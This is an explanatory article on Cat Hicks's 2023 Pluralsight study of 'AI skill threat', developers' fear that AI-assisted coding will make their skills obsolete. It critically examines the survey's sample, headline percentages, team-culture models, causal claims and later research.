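# Cat Hicks's 2023 report on AI skill threat among software developers

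## The report and the idea of AI skill threat

AI skill threat is a software developer's fear, anxiety and worry that their current skills will quickly become obsolete as coding becomes AI-assisted. The psychologist Cat Hicks and her colleagues introduced the term in October 2023, in a study of how developers were adapting to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. More than 3,000 developers and engineering managers answered the survey. Hicks wanted to know how these tools were affecting developers' beliefs about their future, and what might help people through the change. Her explanation focuses more on teams than on the tools. She proposed that a team's ideas about talent, and the way its members treat one another, influence whether developers see AI as a threat.

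### Who published it, and in what forms

Hicks wrote *The New Developer: AI Skill Threat, Identity Change & Developer Thriving* with clinical psychologist Carol Lee and Kristen Foster-Marks. The study came out of the Developer Success Lab, a research group Hicks had founded inside Pluralsight, a technology training company.

The lab released the work in several versions for different readers. Engineering leaders could start with the executive summary in Pluralsight's *The New Developer Research Paper*. Researchers can read the preprint, *The New Developer*, on PsyArXiv (identifier 2gej5), a server where psychologists post papers before journal review. Pluralsight's *The New Developer Whitepaper* is a shorter account for managers, who must give an email address to get it. The lab also built a free Generative-AI Adoption Toolkit for teams with another Pluralsight group, the Technology Center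 of Excellence, according to Pluralsight's *AI in Software Development* (2024).

On the website of her current consultancy, Catharsis, Hicks labels some of her papers "peer-reviewed study" and this one "research study". She also gives it a newer title there, *AI Skill Threat in the transition to Agentic AI*, where "agentic" refers to software that carries out whole programming tasks by itself. That title is a stretch, because the survey dates from 2023, when AI-assisted coding mostly meant asking for suggestions and deciding whether to accept them.

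Hicks holds a doctorate in quantitative experimental psychology from the University of California San Diego, according to LeadDev's speaker biography, *Cat Hicks*. Before Pluralsight she worked at Google and Khan Academy, studying how people learn, and she ran the Developer Success Lab from 2022 to 2025. In a RedMonk podcast interview, *Psychology, Technological Innovation, and Why We Need Science* (2025), she complained that the technology industry had cherry-picked its psychology. It had adopted psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up in a team without being punished, but ignored questions such as whether an organisation treats people fairly. She also thought that too much of the psychology it adopted concerned individuals. In RedMonk's *Clinical Psychology, Scientific Rigor, and Developer Success*, Lee similarly criticised the existing science on developers as dated and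 heavily dependent on psychology from the 1970s.

The lab belonged to Flow, Pluralsight's product for measuring the work of engineering teams. Pluralsight's *Developer Thriving* describes the lab's aim as studying how developers stay productive, work deeply and collaboratively, and have an effect in the real world. Hicks presented the lab's work as open science. In the Pluralsight podcast *How to thrive in tech*, she stressed that the lab studied engineers across the industry as well as Flow users, and shared its findings for free.

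Pluralsight still had a commercial interest in the research. A company that sells courses benefits from research that finds developers anxious about their skills and recommends a culture of learning. Pluralsight ended its announcement of the study, which Data Centre Solutions reprinted as *74% of software developers are planning to upskill in AI-assisted coding*, by pointing readers to its own training. Hicks credits her years there with more than $10 million in "research-driven sales and renewal value". None of this makes the findings wrong, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found. Preregistration limits how far researchers can bend an analysis towards a welcome answer, though it doesn't affect which questions they choose to ask.

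### What the fear is a fear of

The formal definition of AI skill threat mentions only obsolescence, but Hicks and her colleagues use the term for several related worries that have different causes. In her conference talk *Building For The New Developer*, Hicks expressed three of them as the thoughts of an imagined developer: "I won't change my skills fast enough", "I won't be seen fairly" and "I will lose what I love in my work".

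The worry about skills is partly about pace. A programmer may accept that the job will change, as it has many times before, but doubt that they can learn the new version before the old one stops paying.

Fear of unfair judgement has more to do with other people than with the technology. Pluralsight describes developers who expect teammates or managers to misjudge how productive they should be, because those people have mistaken ideas of what AI can do. Suppose a manager reads that an assistant doubles output and plans the next quarter on that basis. If output doesn't double, the developers look slow. This fear grows with the gap between the tool's reputation and its performance, so a developer can think poorly of AI-written code and still feel threatened by AI.

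AI could also take away the part of the work that developers enjoy. Someone who became a programmer because they like working out a solution and writing it down could lose that even if they kept their job, their salary and the respect of their colleagues. Developers who later took part in the lab's workshops talked about the end of coding as a valuable and creative craft.

A training course might help the first of these people a lot. It would help the second little, because that person's problem is the manager's beliefs, and it might not help the third at all.

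The term's meaning also varies slightly. *Avoiding the AI Skill Threat Through Strategic Upskilling*, a DEVOPSdigest article that presents the team's argument at some length, opens by using the term for the failure to keep pace with AI-assisted work, which is what developers fear. Everywhere else, the term refers to the fear itself.

### Why identity comes into it

Press coverage tended to treat AI skill threat as a story about jobs. Computer Weekly's *Fixing developer AI fear is a team effort* began with developers' concern for their job prospects. Hicks and her colleagues did not deny that concern, but by "identity change", a phrase in the study's title, they meant more than job prospects.

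The idea of AI skill threat starts from the observation that developers identify strongly with their profession and its core skills. DEVOPSdigest describes professional identity as a developer's sense of the attributes, skills, knowledge, practices and beliefs that make them part of the professional community. For many developers, writing code is a central part of that identity, because it is how they entered the profession and how others recognised them as belonging. A tool that writes code can therefore make them question what a developer is, even when their employer has no plan to dismiss anyone, and so can changes in what other people expect of them. Hicks told RedMonk that the fear strikes when people think "maybe who I am as a developer isn't good enough".

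A credible promise of no layoffs should settle a fear that is only about employment. But if the fear is also about identity, much of it would remain, and how colleagues define a good developer would also matter.

Hicks also says on her website that the fear reduces developers' engagement, learning and creative problem-solving. This resembles stereotype threat, an older idea in social psychology that Hicks explained to RedMonk in connection with sexist passages she had been reading in classic software books. A person reminded of a negative stereotype about their group has to deal with the reminder, which uses up the mental resources they need for a hard problem. Worry about AI could plausibly work in a similar way, but asking people how they feel and how well they work, as the 2023 survey did, cannot establish that it does.

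### Brilliance and contests

To predict who would feel the threat, Hicks borrowed from research on why some academic fields have so few women. In a 2015 study in *Science*, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked academics in 30 disciplines across the United States about their field-specific ability beliefs, or beliefs about what it takes to succeed in a particular field. One such belief, called a brilliance belief, is that success depends more on inborn talent than on learning and effort. Women earned a smaller share of the doctorates in disciplines where academics held this belief more strongly.

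Ginther and Kahn challenged this result in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*. They re-ran the models with each field's scores on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, split into their parts, and concluded that a field's mathematical content tracked its share of women and that beliefs about innate ability were irrelevant. Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, objected that the variables in the new model were too strongly correlated for it to separate their effects. They reported that beliefs about brilliance still had an independent role in analyses without that flaw. This dispute is about what explains the gender gap in doctorates. Hicks needed only the more modest claim that people pick up ideas about what success requires in their field and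 measure themselves against them.

She also needed a link between those ideas and how people behave at work. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015) suggested one in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*. If a field prizes raw intellect, its members have reason to display theirs, and they can do so only by comparing themselves with others, by winning arguments, entering contests and pouncing on other people's mistakes. Cooperation is a poor way to display intellect because nobody can tell afterwards who contributed what.

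In 2022, Andrea Vial and colleagues tested the link between valuing brilliance and "masculinity-contest cultures", workplaces that treat aggressiveness, independence and personal ambition as essential to success. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ruthless Competition, Top-Dog Cultures, and Too Few Women* describes their four studies. In a pilot, 302 members of the public tended to see fields that value brilliance as cutthroat. The same association appeared among 1,347 academics and was stronger in women. Women who thought their field prized brilliance also felt less belonging and more imposterism, which is doubt about one's own ability despite evidence of competence.

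The other two studies were experiments. In one, Vial and colleagues showed 273 people a fictional job advertisement and varied how much it emphasized brilliance. The emphasis led women, but not men, to expect more of a contest culture. In the last study, 276 people imagined asking an acquaintance what a company was like to work for. Some were told that asking for advice there was fine, and others that it was seen as a sign of weakness. The second answer made the job less appealing to women and, to a lesser degree, men. When the company prized brilliance but had no such contest culture, women were as interested in the job as men.

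Hicks applied the idea to software and dropped the word "masculinity". She uses "contest culture" to mean a team culture in which people must keep proving their technical worth in competition with colleagues. Her examples include talk of "rockstar developers" who were born geniuses, and the colleague who mentions having written a first line of code at six. Hicks holds that contest cultures and beliefs about brilliance encourage each other. The experiments by Vial and colleagues support only the claim that an emphasis on brilliance leads people to expect a contest culture. The participants were members of the public, so whether the effect carries over to software teams under pressure from a new technology was still an open question in 2023.

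### Developer Thriving

Hicks had her own model of the opposite kind of team, called Developer Thriving, which the lab had released earlier the same year. Pluralsight's *Thriving Blobs* (2023) lists its four factors as learning culture, agency, belonging, and self-efficacy and motivation. A team with a learning culture treats learning, and the mistakes it involves, as a valued part of the work. Agency is having a real say in how one works. Belonging is a developer's sense of being accepted and cared about as a member of the team. Self-efficacy is the confidence that one can solve the problem at hand, which helps sustain motivation when the problem is hard.

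Hicks, Lee and Ramsey (2024), in *Developer Thriving*, tested the model on 1,282 full-time developers in more than 12 industries and found that the factors predicted how productive the developers considered themselves. Pluralsight adds that scores differed little by years of coding, type of role or industry. These results are decent evidence that the model describes how developers experience their work, but weaker evidence that thriving raises output, because the same people rated both their surroundings and their own productivity, and someone having a good year is likely to rate both highly.

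The main contrast in the 2023 study used only two of the four factors, learning culture and belonging. Hicks contrasted them with brilliance beliefs and contest culture so that the two sides would match. Learning culture and brilliance beliefs each define a good developer (someone who learns, or someone who is brilliant), while belonging and contest culture each describe how the team treats its members (it cares whether they belong, or it expects them to prove themselves).

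A hypothetical example shows how much this might matter. A company gives two teams the same coding assistant. On one team, developers earn respect by writing clever code quickly, and the assistant can now write passable code in seconds. Asking how to use it looks weak, so everyone experiments alone and assumes the others are doing better. A developer who let a bug through because the assistant's suggestion seemed right keeps quiet, and the next person makes the same mistake. On the other team, someone shares their screen to show the group a suggestion that seemed right but was wrong. The group works out which tasks to give the assistant, and a member who is slow to learn it can say so without losing respect.

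From this contrast, Hicks and her colleagues predicted that developers who report a contest culture and hold brilliance beliefs would report more AI skill threat, and that those who report a learning culture and a sense of belonging would report less. The lab's own summaries are imprecise about whose beliefs count. Pluralsight describes engineers who themselves believe strongly in competition and innate brilliance, while DEVOPSdigest emphasizes teams that keep asking developers to prove their competence. The survey went to individuals, so "culture" in its results means how a team member sees the team.

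## How many developers were anxious, and which ones

A little under half of the developers in the 2023 survey reported some anxiety about AI. How far this result applies to developers in general depends on who answered and exactly what the researchers asked.

### Who answered

Hicks and her colleagues recruited through social media (X, Facebook, Mastodon, LinkedIn and Reddit), professional mailing lists, and banner advertisements on Flow and on Pluralsight's course library, Skills. Their final sample had 3,267 people, whom Pluralsight's white paper divides into 2,472 individual contributors (developers who don't manage other people) and 795 managers.

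Reported sample sizes differ because some accounts include the managers. On her consultancy's website, Hicks gives the full 3,267 and calls them all developers. Pluralsight (2023) similarly reported "more than 3,000 developers and software engineers" in its press release. In her conference slides, Hicks cites "2400+ professional developers", which matches the number of individual contributors. The slides put the 43% figure for AI skill threat next to this smaller number, so the headline percentages probably exclude the managers.

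This was a convenience sample of people who saw the advertisements and chose to answer. The likely bias is easy to guess for some questions. For example, people who see a banner while using a training platform are more likely than most developers to be planning to learn something. It is harder to guess how the sample biases the results on anxiety, because a survey about AI might attract worried people or put them off.

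Hicks also deliberately recruited from groups that developer surveys tend to miss. She reports that women, non-binary developers and developers of color make up more than 30% of participants across her research programs, which she considers far above the norm. Recruiting this way makes comparisons between groups more reliable, but it can distort the overall percentages. If a more anxious group makes up a larger share of the sample than of the profession, the overall figure is too high unless the researchers weight the answers to correct for it. Pluralsight does not mention weighting in its press release or executive summary, nor does it give the dates of the survey, the countries it covered, the response scale or the size of each demographic group.

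### What the 45% and the 43% measured

The report's two headline figures come from separate questions, whose wording Computer Weekly printed. Of the developers surveyed, 45% were at least somewhat anxious or uneasy about "how generative AI will change software ...", and 43% were at least somewhat worried that many of their current skills "will become obsolete very quickly".

Only the 43% figure matches Hicks's definition of AI skill threat. A developer can feel uneasy about how AI will change software development without doubting their own skills. They may, for example, expect buggier products, security holes, or a duller job.

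Pluralsight's press release says 45% of developers feel that "the value of their current skill sets are threatened", which combines the percentage from the broad question with the meaning of the narrow one. The company's *Generative-AI Adoption Toolkit* says 45% showed worry, anxiety and fear about whether they could succeed with their current skills, though neither question, as Computer Weekly printed them, mentions success. Pluralsight's executive summary gives the number more carefully, as 43-45%, but keeps the wording about success. The trade press then repeated the looser claims. HR Dive reported that about 45% showed evidence of AI skill threat, and Computer Weekly wrote that "the majority of developers" experienced it, in the same article that gave the correct percentages.

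Neither 45% nor 43% is a majority. A majority may have said yes to at least one of the questions, since the share who did is between 45% (if everyone with the skills worry also had the general one) and 88% (if nobody had both). But Pluralsight's summaries don't report that share, and people who worry about one of these things probably tend to worry about the other.

The results for the two questions differ by only two percentage points, but mixing them up could still mislead a manager. A manager who reads that 45% of developers feel their skills are under threat will probably think of training, which does little for a developer who is uneasy about the quality of the software.

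The cut-off, "at least somewhat", has a larger effect because it groups mildly worried developers with very worried ones. The result would be 43% if 35% of developers were somewhat worried about their skills and 8% were very worried. It would also be 43% if 10% were somewhat worried and 33% very worried, which would mean serious distress in the profession. Mild worry about skills going out of date is fairly ordinary among programmers, most of whom have seen a few languages and frameworks fall out of fashion. Without the full spread of answers, we can't tell how many of the 43% found the worry a real burden.

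### Plans to learn and opinions of the tools

The survey also found that 74% of developers planned to build skills in AI-assisted coding. According to Pluralsight, about 60% reported that they or their immediate team already used AI tools, and 28% viewed the quality of AI-assisted coding negatively overall.

In its toolkit, Pluralsight presents the 74% as encouraging news about the anxious developers, who are "poised and eager to address the threat they're feeling". But the two percentages don't establish how many of the anxious developers planned to learn. If both describe the same respondents, anywhere from 19% to 45% of the sample could have been both anxious and planning to learn. At the low end, more than half of the anxious developers would have had no such plan. Ticking a box about future learning also takes no effort, and some respondents were already customers of a training company.

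The 60% looks high next to the 44% of developers who used AI tools in 2023, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers annually. The two figures are compatible because Hicks and her colleagues also counted developers whose teammates used the tools. A good number of their respondents therefore had little or no first-hand experience of AI-assisted coding. Some of the opinions about its quality, and some of the fear, probably came from what people had read or heard.

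### Differences between groups

The largest published difference was by race. Among racially minoritized developers (the study's term for developers from racial groups treated as minorities), 56% had a negative opinion of the quality of AI-assisted coding, compared with 28% of all developers. In its press release, Pluralsight described this more broadly as a negative perception "of AI".

Racially minoritized developers reported more AI skill threat than other developers. Hicks writes "nearly 2x more" in her slides, which could mean that nearly twice as many people reported the threat or that their average score was nearly twice as high. Yet racially minoritized developers were also more likely to plan to learn AI-assisted coding, and they had high confidence in their coding ability. Women and LGBTQ+ developers were less likely to plan to learn it, and more of them felt left out when their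 teams adopted AI.

Racially minoritized developers reported low opinions of AI tools, high self-confidence, high threat and strong plans to learn. This combination makes more sense if part of the fear is about being judged unfairly than if fear simply puts people off learning. A developer who expects colleagues to doubt their competence has good reason to learn a tool they consider poor, because refusing to use it might count against them. The survey can't confirm this explanation.

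One of Hicks's two interpretations of the group differences was unequal access. In her announcement of the study, quoted in *AI stuff to code effectively requires time and $* (Tanglao, 2025), she wrote that less upskilling among women and LGBTQ+ people was "potentially signaling a lack of resources", and warned that such gaps could become barriers to people's careers. Learning a new tool takes working time and often a paid licence, and employers don't provide these equally. The finding that women and LGBTQ+ developers felt left out of their teams' adoption of AI supports this interpretation.

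Hicks's other interpretation was that developers who rate AI-written code poorly may have noticed real faults in it, and she urged companies to learn from them.

A company would act differently on each explanation. If access is the problem, it should provide licences and time to practise. If the critics are right about the code, it should check the code more carefully or slow down, since training the critics wouldn't address their concerns. Both explanations could be true, perhaps of different groups. Some developers may also have no plan to learn AI-assisted coding because they can already do it, and some may object to the technology on ethical or environmental grounds.

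The published numbers leave the size of these differences uncertain. The comparison with "all developers" understates the racial gap because the 28% includes racially minoritized developers. If they made up a fifth of respondents, the figure for everyone else would be 21%, and the gap would be 35 percentage points instead of 28.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Even if the group had only 100 people, the usual margin of error on the 56% would be about 10 points either way. The makeup of the groups being compared is a more serious concern. The white paper's comparison of AI skill threat by race covers 1,647 people, about half the sample, and could be misleading if the other half felt differently about AI. The survey was also international, and who counts as a racial minority depends on the country. If minoritized respondents came disproportionately from certain countries, some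 of the apparent racial gap could reflect differences between job markets.

Pluralsight's summaries describe women's and LGBTQ+ developers' intent to upskill only as "significantly lower", without giving percentages. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and in a large sample even a small difference can qualify. If 600 women and 1,800 men had answered, a gap of about four percentage points in the share planning to learn would have been enough. A company might reasonably ignore a gap of four points and be alarmed by one of twenty, but it can't tell from the summaries which it faces.

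Hicks also told her audience that AI skill threat is not "an experience thing". She may have meant years in the profession, which would contradict the common assumption that older programmers are more frightened. But on another slide she asks whether experience "with this change" reduces the threat, so she may have meant experience with AI tools.

### How the picture has changed since 2023

Developers gave these answers no later than October 2023, before coding agents were common, although Hicks now cites the study as "Hicks et al., 2025" on her consultancy's website.

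The 2023 percentages are a poor guide to how developers feel now, because AI tools have changed enormously and far more developers use them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the estimate was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it was up to 27 hours for publicly available models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Stack Overflow found that the share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Fear of obsolescence could have grown with the tools' abilities, or faded as people got used to them.

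Later surveys don't settle the matter because they measured other things. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of developers said AI was not a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier (Tech Brew, 2025). A developer who expects to keep their job but write much less code could honestly give that answer and also tell Hicks that their skills will soon be obsolete. The four-point drop is at most a weak sign of growing worry.

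In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 33% of the 18,876 people who answered a question about happiness at work were unhappy and 22% were happy. Stack Overflow connects this with rapid innovation and uncertainty, but the question doesn't distinguish unhappiness about AI from unhappiness about pay, layoffs or a bad manager.

Interview studies get closer to what Hicks meant by identity. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company began introducing AI in January 2025 with GitHub Copilot. After complaints about code quality, it introduced Claude Code, which can carry out whole programming tasks. Using AI was voluntary, but the company promoted the tools heavily and gave staff a five-level scale for rating themselves, from novice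 to agentic use.

The interviewees described anxiety about being accountable for AI-written code, disruption to their identity as craftspeople, loss of meaning, heavier mental work, and distress about an uncertain future. Few of them opposed AI. Alami and colleagues found these problems both among people who barely used the tools and among people who had automated whole workflows with them, which suggests the discomfort isn't just resistance from those who haven't tried AI. Pressure to adopt AI and unclear rules about its use made these problems worse. Some people didn't tell their colleagues about their experiments with AI because they feared being judged.

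That last finding is close to what Hicks would predict for a team where asking for help looks weak. But all 21 interviewees were volunteers from one company, and the director of the AI program was one of them and had helped recruit the others. Interviews like these can show that a feeling exists and what prompts it, but not how common it is.

The same limit applies to a larger but less detailed study. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, most of whom the researchers found through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Stress came from learning the tools, being responsible for the resulting work, and having to prepare for a changing career. One question asked how, if at all, the growth of AI had "created concerns, uncertainty, or pressure" about the respondent's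 future in software. Because that wording invites people to describe worries, the answers can't be used to count how many people were worried, and the researchers do not treat their sample as representative.

Rudrajit Choudhuri and colleagues studied what developers want from AI, using survey data from more than 1,300 developers and interviews with 22 who were already fluent in AI. Their article appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue* in May 2026, and co-author Brian Houck summarised it in DX's *The AI-native developer*. Developers felt that coding, debugging, design and testing were closely tied to their identity, but were open to more help from AI with all of these.

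*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft, found a firmer limit on what developers wanted AI to do. They wanted it to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself, and where they drew the line depended on which work they saw as part of their professional identity. The two findings are compatible if developers welcome help with their central work as long as they remain in charge of it. The survey supports Hicks's view that identity affects how developers respond to AI, but it doesn't measure fear, since someone can want to keep a task without being afraid of losing it.

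In interviews for the *ACM Queue* study, some mid-career developers were unsure whether their engineering was still improving or they had become "just better at prompting". Their worry that they had stopped gaining new skills wasn't covered by Hicks's 2023 question, which asked whether people's existing skills would become obsolete. The most advanced users, who ran several AI agents at once, expected AI to write 90-100% of code within two years, and DX reports that this prospect energised them. Choudhuri and colleagues chose interviewees who were fluent in AI, so they would have missed most of the people who found the change so unpleasant that they avoided the tools.

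Experience may also matter more than Hicks's slide suggests. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that more experienced engineers feel a larger difference between programming with and without AI. This doesn't contradict Hicks, since a larger change isn't necessarily more frightening, but it does suggest that the interview evidence on identity could be skewed, because much of it comes from experienced engineers. *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, which describes a shift in identity from "coder to conductor", relies on interviews with 12 senior engineers, and 19 of the 21 people in the Danish study had worked in software for at least ten years. Only one of those 33 interviewees was a junior engineer.

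## How team culture was linked to the anxiety

AI skill threat was about twice as common among developers who described their team as a contest as among those who felt that their team valued learning and cared about them. In her 2024 conference slides, Hicks gave the figures as 63% for "Contest Culture" and 32% for "Thriving Culture" (a learning culture combined with belonging). If culture causes that gap, companies could reduce the fear by changing their team culture, however AI develops.

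### What the 32% and the 63% compare

Each percentage appears on a chart with two bars, "Not present" and "Present". Hicks didn't label what the percentages measure, but they are almost certainly the share of developers with AI skill threat among those who reported each culture. She introduced the charts by asking whether thriving culture mitigates the threat and whether contest culture makes it worse, and the overall figure of 43% falls between the two percentages. *The New Developer* also reports in its abstract that both links ran in the directions the researchers had predicted.

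The slides have no percentage for either "Not present" bar and no rule for when a culture counted as present. If the researchers set a high cut-off for contest culture, the 63% describes only the harshest teams. If they set a low one, it also covers teams with ordinary workplace rivalry, which would be much more alarming. The thriving culture result also depends on whether a developer had to report both learning and belonging or only a high average of the two.

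A team can have both a thriving culture and a contest culture, or neither, so some respondents could count towards both percentages and others towards neither. Ambitious colleagues, for example, may teach one another a great deal and still compete for the hardest problems, while colleagues on an indifferent team don't teach or compete.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 50 developers had reported a contest culture, the margin of error on the 63% would be about 13 percentage points, and the low end of that range, 50%, would still be well above 32%.

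### From brilliance to anxiety

Hicks and her colleagues also modelled how a contest culture might lead to AI skill threat. In their first model, brilliance beliefs and contest culture were linked to more imposterism, which was linked to more AI skill threat.

The report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, explains that developers doubt themselves "because they believe that they must be innately brilliant and ruthlessly competitive". A developer who believes that good programmers are born, and whose colleagues expect constant proof of talent, may see struggling with a problem as a sign of lacking talent, although it is a normal part of learning. This self-doubt can leave the developer with little confidence in finding a new role when AI starts to write code.

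The researchers tested this chain with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that researchers measure contest culture, imposterism and AI skill threat in standard deviations, a common unit of spread:

- Developers who score one unit higher on contest culture score 0.5 units higher on imposterism, on average.
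- Among developers with the same contest culture score, those who score one unit higher on imposterism score 0.4 units higher on AI skill threat.
- The indirect effect, which runs through imposterism, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Among developers with the same imposterism score, those who score one unit higher on contest culture score 0.1 units higher on AI skill threat. This is the direct effect.
- The total effect is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so two-thirds of the link runs through imposterism.

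Hicks described her results as "statistically significant in a mediation analysis" and referred her audience to the paper for the details. As with the differences between groups, significance alone doesn't show that the effect is large. If the two paths in the mediation were each 0.14, the indirect effect would be only 0.02, but it would still be statistically significant by the usual test in a sample of 2,400 people.

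Imposterism and AI skill threat are also similar. A developer who doubts their own ability will probably doubt that it will be worth much in future, so part of the second path may come from asking about one insecurity in two ways. The overlap is only partial, because a programmer can be confident in their ability and still expect demand for excellent programmers to shrink.

Racially minoritized developers don't fit the model well, because they had both high AI skill threat and high confidence in their coding. Some may still have felt like impostors, since confidence in a task is different from confidence that others will recognise one's competence. But self-doubt probably isn't the only cause of the anxiety.

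### From learning to effective teams

The second model starts with learning culture and belonging. Developers who reported more of these rated their own productivity higher, and those who rated their productivity higher considered their teams more effective. Pluralsight adds that confidence in one's coding went with higher productivity, and that "role-based belonging" went with both higher productivity and greater team effectiveness.

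This model does not include AI skill threat. The evidence linking learning and belonging to less fear is a separate result, in which Pluralsight says they "predicted a decrease in AI Skill Threat". In statistics, "predicted" can mean that people who scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on another, even if nobody's fear decreased.

On her consultancy's website, Hicks describes learning and belonging as "buffering" the threat. Psychologists often use that word for something that reduces the harm a stress does. To show buffering, the researchers would need to find that developers on teams with a learning culture remained more productive than equally frightened developers elsewhere. A lower rate of fear on those teams wouldn't show this, and the second model doesn't test for it either.

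The model could describe software teams at almost any time, not only while they are adopting AI. The lab's earlier work on Developer Thriving, which wasn't about AI, had already found that learning culture and belonging predicted self-rated productivity. The new result is more believable because it repeats that finding, but it offers little insight into AI adoption in particular.

### Which came first

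The study was a cross-sectional survey, which asks each person once, so it can show that contest culture and AI skill threat tend to occur together, but not that the culture came first. Mediation analysis doesn't solve this, because the researcher chooses the order of the variables before running it.

Suppose the order in the invented example is reversed, so that fear of AI makes developers doubt themselves, and self-doubt makes their colleagues seem more competitive. The same data then give an indirect effect of about 0.21, compared with 0.2 in the original order, so it is nearly impossible to tell the two explanations apart from these results. A manager should change the team if the original order is right, but if the reverse is right, that might do little until the fear subsides.

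The causation could plausibly run the other way, since an anxious developer may hear a colleague's harmless question about their code as a challenge. Outside events could also produce both the anxiety and the culture. After layoffs, for example, developers have good reason to compete with one another and to worry about the value of their skills, even if neither causes the other.

Another weakness is that each respondent supplied every measure. Pluralsight's *Generative AI toolkit* (2025) suggests the kinds of question a company might use to assess its own teams, such as whether members are encouraged to make mistakes, whether they are accepted for who they are, and whether they worry that generative AI will make their skills obsolete. Answers to all of these depend partly on mood. A developer having a miserable month might rate the team as competitive and feel threatened by AI, while a teammate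 having a good month does neither. Their answers would add to the link between contest culture and AI skill threat, although both work in the same culture.

This problem, which the Developer Thriving study shared, is probably worse in the second model, where people judged both their own productivity and their team's effectiveness. Even if they judged accurately, the team's effectiveness could have raised their productivity, since an effective team gives its members clear tasks and quick help. According to Computer Weekly, the report nevertheless states that higher productivity "in turn positively impacted their team's effectiveness".

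Researchers could reduce these problems by asking several members of each team about its culture and checking whether they agree. They could also survey the same people again some months later to see whether developers on contest teams become more anxious than developers elsewhere who started out equally anxious.

### Reasons to take the link seriously

Timing is one argument for the report's view that team culture influenced developers' anxiety about AI, rather than the reverse. Generative AI was new in 2023, and most developers had begun to think seriously about it only in the previous year or so. Many of their teams' habits, and many of their own beliefs about talent, must have been older. Fear of AI can hardly have created that culture, although it may have affected how developers described it in the survey.

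Preregistration also makes it less likely that the reported links were due to chance. It doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a researcher can correctly predict that two things will go together and be wrong about why.

The quality of the questions is harder to judge. Hicks said the team created "brand-new measures" and built on scales that researchers had already validated. Pluralsight describes the AI skill threat questions in its toolkit as empirically validated, tested on a large number of people and designed to be stable. If so, the answers contain less random noise than answers to a hastily written questionnaire. But a miserable month can still affect how people answer well-designed questions.

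Earlier research supports some steps of the first model better than others. The job-advertisement experiment by Vial and colleagues supports the link between brilliance and contest culture, at least in women's expectations. The University of Edinburgh's *Women and early-career academics more likely to feel like "impostors"* describes a study of academics in the United States that supports the step from brilliance to self-doubt. The more a discipline seemed to require raw talent, the more women and early-career academics in it felt professionally inadequate. The pattern was especially strong among women from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. This finding was also an association, and the study looked at a different profession and did not involve AI.

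The last step, from self-doubt to fear of AI, had the least earlier research to support it because the fear was so new. The 2023 report also differed from the earlier work on gender. Hicks and her co-authors wrote that the process held "regardless of gender", whereas several of the earlier effects had been stronger in women or confined to them. Software may differ from academia in this respect, or the questions about AI may have measured a kind of self-doubt that men share.

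A later survey of 442 developers, *Modeling Developer Burnout with GenAI Adoption* (2025), had similar results on resources at work. It used the job demands–resources model, in which burnout depends on the balance between what a job demands of people and what it gives them to cope with. Adopting generative AI was associated with higher demands and more burnout, while job resources and a positive view of the technology were associated with less burnout. The similar results make it less likely that Hicks's finding was a fluke, but the later survey measured burnout rather than AI skill threat. Both studies also relied on self-reports, so they may share the same bias.

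Hicks also rejected the competing explanation that developers fear AI because they lack experience. Her slide about this has the labels "team incongruent" and "team congruent", which may refer to whether a developer's own use of AI matched the team's. If she meant experience with AI tools, and developers who had used them were just as afraid as those who hadn't, giving everyone a licence would be unlikely to remove the fear. That would make a cultural explanation more plausible, though it wouldn't prove it.

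If she meant years in the profession instead, the result is a little puzzling. Junior developers, like the early-career academics, should feel more like impostors, and by the first model they should then report more AI skill threat. Perhaps senior developers have a different reason to be afraid, having spent longer acquiring skills that AI might replace, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

### "In half" and "25–30%"

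Hicks makes a stronger claim on the website of her consultancy, which sells research and advice to engineering organisations. She describes learning and belonging there as "cutting AI Skill Threat rates in half". This matches the slides if developers in thriving cultures, 32% of whom reported the threat, are compared with those in contest cultures, who had the highest rate shown, at 63%. But 32% is only about a quarter lower than the 43% rate among all developers.

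The fairest comparison would be with developers who did not report a thriving culture, but their bar has no number. We can calculate that number for different shares of developers in thriving cultures, assuming the 32% and 43% come from the same sample.

| Developers reporting a thriving culture (assumed) | AI skill threat among the rest | How much lower 32% is |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 31% |
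| 50% | 54% | 41% |
| 66% | 64% | 50% |
| 75% | 76% | 58% |

Describing the difference as "in half" would be fair if about two-thirds of developers reported a thriving culture, but an exaggeration if only a quarter did.

The word "cutting" is misleading whatever the share, because it describes a change, and the survey measured a difference between groups. Suppose that confident developers prefer relaxed teams and tend to leave competitive ones. Thriving teams would then have less AI skill threat even if culture had no effect on fear. In that case, a manager who turned a contest team into a learning team would not make its members any less worried.

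Hicks told RedMonk that *The New Developer* was a "large scale observational study". She contrasted research that provides "a good map to the landscape" with interventions, which develop "evidence about mechanisms". But on her consultancy's website she writes, less accurately, that the same study "documents the psychological mechanism" by which AI tools trigger the threat.

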